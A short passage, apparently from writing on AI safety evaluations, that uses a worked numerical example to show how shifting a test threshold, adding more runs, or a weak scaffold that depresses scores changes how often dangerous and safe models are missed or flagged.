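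Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose safe models score 40 on average on a test and dangerous ones score 60, with a standard deviation of 10 for both. A threshold of 50 misses 16% of dangerous models and flags 16% of safe ones. Lowering it to 40 misses 2% of dangerous models but flags half of the safe ones. Halving the standard deviation would reduce both errors to 2% at a threshold of 50. If all the variation came from chance differences between runs, four times as many runs would achieve this. But if a weak scaffold also lowered every dangerous model's score by ten points, the more precise test would miss half of them at the same threshold.
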